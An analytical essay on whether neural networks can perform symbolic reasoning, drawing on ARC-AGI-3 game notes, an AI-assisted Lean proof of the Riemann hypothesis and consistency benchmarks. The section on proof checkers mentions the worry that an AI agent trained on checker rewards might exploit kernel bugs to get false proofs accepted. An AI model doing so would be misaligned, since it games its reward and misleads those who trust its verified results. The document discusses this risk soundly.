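Astra's notes on the games resemble algebra. In a game with extendable arms, it described a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two arms. In other notes, it matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything, all in a single line. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and compact than those of any earlier model, and describes them as symbolic models of the game.

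When ARC Prize also let Astra run code, in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

In the standard harness, a model keeps none of its thinking except its notes, so Astra probably relies on them when it chooses later moves. ARC Prize did not test this by altering the notes, though McCoy and colleagues ran that kind of test on the internal states of GPT-OSS.

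Marcus has argued for almost a decade that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and operations on them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model now creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world in some of its most impressive work. Astra's notes support his claim if he means that symbols are useful for such problems.

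These results are poor evidence for the stronger claim that people must build in the symbolic part. ARC Prize gave the model no notation and, in the two main harnesses, no code tools. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a network trained by gradient descent learned to invent symbols for an unfamiliar game and use them correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call this implementing a symbolic system. PRO-LONG is closer to the hybrid that Marcus recommends, because an ordinary computer executes the model's programs exactly, much as a proof checker verifies a model's mathematics.

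It is somewhat unclear what OpenAI's system contains. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may use tools that an outside tester cannot see, and Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works. He considers the robustness of its symbolic models the key question, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games can't settle this, because their mechanics are deterministic and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

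## Research mathematics solved and easy questions missed

Formal mathematics is the strictest symbolic task that models now attempt. In Lean, the language Mohsenvand used for the multiplication proofs, a proof is a text that a program either accepts or rejects. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and describes how it spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that proofs used to need. This two-line proof shows that if two statements hold, they also hold in the opposite order:

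```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Here p and q stand for any two statements, and h is a proof of "p and q". The second line splits h into its two halves and joins them in reverse order. If a model writes h.left first, the text is almost identical to the correct version, but Lean rejects it because it gives a proof of p where a proof of q is required.

In a long proof, later results depend on earlier ones, so a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. Suppose a proof arrives at 0 = 1 by mistake. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal and every equation becomes provable, including false ones.

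### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem to fall so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a known smooth estimate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

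On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

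The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. The formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

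A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. People had settled that in advance for the Riemann Hypothesis, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a 2025 report on the relevant part of Lean's library, already included a formal statement of it. A proof could also depend on an unproved assumption, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

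On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version too. Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein's own guide to it, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of its ingredients unproved.

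### Who did what

By his own account, Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then worked out much of the technical argument, including parts in a field where Alpöge says he has little mastery. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also contributed ideas. Alpöge singles out its suggestion that, for a sum of length X, a chain of constructions called theta lifts should have √X links, so that the chain gets longer as the sum does.

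Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. He may be right about this proof, and nothing in Alpöge's account suggests that a one-line request would have been enough.

It is less convincing as a general point about AI and open problems. In October, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI says almost all of them came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. People still chose the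 problems, but they did not guide the model through the proofs.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This statement means that no formula-like procedure of feasible size can compute the permanent of a matrix, although the determinant, a closely related quantity, is easy to compute.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

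Most of these successes needed an argument that covers infinitely many cases, which a machine cannot produce just by trying cases one at a time. That kind of search can refute a claim about all graphs, since one counterexample is enough, but counterexamples were a minority of the AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 372 October results, 78 were counterexamples.

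### What the checker contributes

A network that writes proofs in Lean has to come up with the idea of the proof, break it into smaller claims (lemmas), and write each one out formally. Lean's checker rejects text that contains an error and reports where the error is, so the network can try again.

The checker can reject incorrect proofs, but it is useful only if something else proposes correct ones often enough. In these systems, a network trained by gradient descent proposes them. A program could in principle find any proof that exists by listing every possible text and checking each one, but there are far too many texts to check. With 50 symbols to choose from, a single line of 40 characters can be any of about 10^68 texts.

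Proof checkers can also supply a training signal. In November 2025, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's work on its silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Lean project's timeline. The system, AlphaProof, learned by attempting millions of formal problems and received a reward when Lean accepted a proof. This is outcome reward with an unusually strict check, since a proof with any error earns nothing.

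Strict rewards are hard to learn from if success is rare, as with hidden parity. Proofs help here because the model can state a lemma and have it checked before the rest of the proof exists. A correct lemma is verified partial progress, and nobody has to write the intermediate steps in advance. But the checker does not establish that the lemma is useful, so the model still has to learn which lemmas lead towards the theorem. Otherwise, it could prove true but irrelevant ones indefinitely.

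The checker must be sound, particularly if its verdict is the reward, since training would then reinforce any trick that gets a false proof accepted. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, including in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether each proof is accepted. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked, but the worry led him to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

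### Is it a hybrid?

A defender of the limit can reply that a network with a proof checker is a hybrid, so its success is not a counterexample to a claim about networks. "Hybrid" is a fair description of the whole system, which resembles those that Chollet favours, and Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI. But whether the result counts against the limit depends on which part did the discrete reasoning. If a network can get such reasoning done only by passing it to another program, such as a calculator, the network is still limited.

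Lean does a little of the symbolic work. Its built-in routines, called tactics, can carry out arithmetic or simplify an expression without the author writing every step, much as a calculator would. But tactics don't determine what to prove, and mathematicians had them for years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. To produce a proof that Lean accepted, a network also had to make many thousands of discrete choices, naming the right lemma with the right conditions in the right place each time.

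If the checker was used only in training, the case for calling the result a hybrid is even weaker. The finished network contains no symbolic part, only weights that gradient descent adjusted. The checker influenced those weights only through the reward, which is one of the better training signals that the test for a fundamental limit allows.

Models have also solved problems without a checker. In July 2025, as djbinder recalls, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without access to Lean, and human graders marked the proofs. Olympiad problems are much easier than open problems, but they require complete proofs, and the contest uses new problems every year.

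The October results are harder to interpret. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, leaving about 216 without one. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. Even if all 17 were among the 216, 92% of that group had no known fault. But four days is a short time to read hundreds of research proofs. A model may also use a checker while it works without publishing a complete formal proof.

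The hybrid argument is strongest on reliability. Rubinstein notes that one checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results of the Riemann proof depend. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, there would be only a 23% chance that all of them were correct. No model or mathematician has been shown to have an error rate that low. An exact checker makes a result of this length trustworthy, much as the voting program did for the million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

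How far the success extends beyond mathematics is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they might not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The disagreement matters less for discrete and symbolic reasoning, because logic, arithmetic and formal grammar all have definite tests.

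### Changing the names and numbers

A proof has to be found only once, and failures on other problems don't make it less valuable. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 results represent success or progress on roughly 9% of them. Failures matter more in everyday use, where a model may occasionally fail at a task it can do. Critics take such failures on easy questions as a sign that the model never learned the rule.

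Their usual test is symbolic invariance. Suppose Mia has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, which leaves 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. If Omar has 7 boxes of 3 marbles and gives away 4 marbles, he has 7 × 3 − 4 = 17 left. Both problems have the form a × b − c, so anyone who has understood the first can solve the second. A model that matches problems to remembered examples might solve only the one that resembles an example it remembers.

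In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The tested models' scores varied between versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. When they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%, often because the models used the clause in their calculations. For example, models subtracted five kiwis from a total because the problem said those five were smaller than average. They concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

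Changing only the names in a problem is a clean test because the calculation stays the same. New numbers are a less clean test because they can make the arithmetic harder, and a model that applies the right rule may then make a multiplication error. Adding an irrelevant clause tests whether a model can tell which facts matter, and it exposed a real weakness in the models of 2024. However, the strongest of them lost little accuracy when only the names and numbers changed, which is consistent with a weakness that shrinks with better training.

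### An exam that people find easy

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) updates the test with 544 questions, some with images, grouped into families of four closely related ones. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

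The Google researchers wanted failures that would look absurd. They kept a starting question only if people could solve it without special knowledge and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because of this selection, the exam can't show how common such failures are among easy questions in general.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and related questions, these five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the weaker models fell below 20%.

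Occasional slips, rather than a failure of invariance, could explain the fall from about 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right, and a 61% chance of getting sixteen. The consistency score also combines failures caused by changes to the question with failures caused by variation between attempts at the same question, which *GSM-Symbolic* would keep apart. Only the former would suggest that the model depends on the wording.

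The five best models succeeded on every family of questions when given four attempts, so they were capable of these tasks but did not execute them reliably.

### Eyes or symbols?

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If that share also holds for the five best models, which are wrong about 3% of the time, less than 1% of their answers are wrong for any other reason. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbolic tasks, as one would expect if the model misreads the picture at the start, since further reasoning about a miscounted row of mugs leads to the same wrong number.

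Most of the errors are in recognition, the part that Chollet would leave to deep learning, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics' argument predicts. Some questions require both symbolic reasoning and recognition. To name the colour of the third letter, the model has to count to three and then recognise the colour, so a wrong answer may come from either step.

Few of the exam's 544 questions are purely symbolic. 32 involve manipulating symbols strictly by rule, and 12 involve simple arithmetic. Another 52 ask for answers in a strict form, such as avoiding a certain word, but these test a model's ability to suppress its usual way of writing as much as its ability to apply a rule. One error in the 32 symbol-manipulation questions changes that category's score by about 3 percentage points, so the exam could miss a small weakness in symbolic reasoning and could not measure one precisely.

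SimpleBench gives some further evidence from questions without pictures. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with trick wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers used to state on its site that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out. With only nine people, a gap of about two points was never firm evidence of a human advantage. The trick questions also test attention to the situation more than the exact use of rules.
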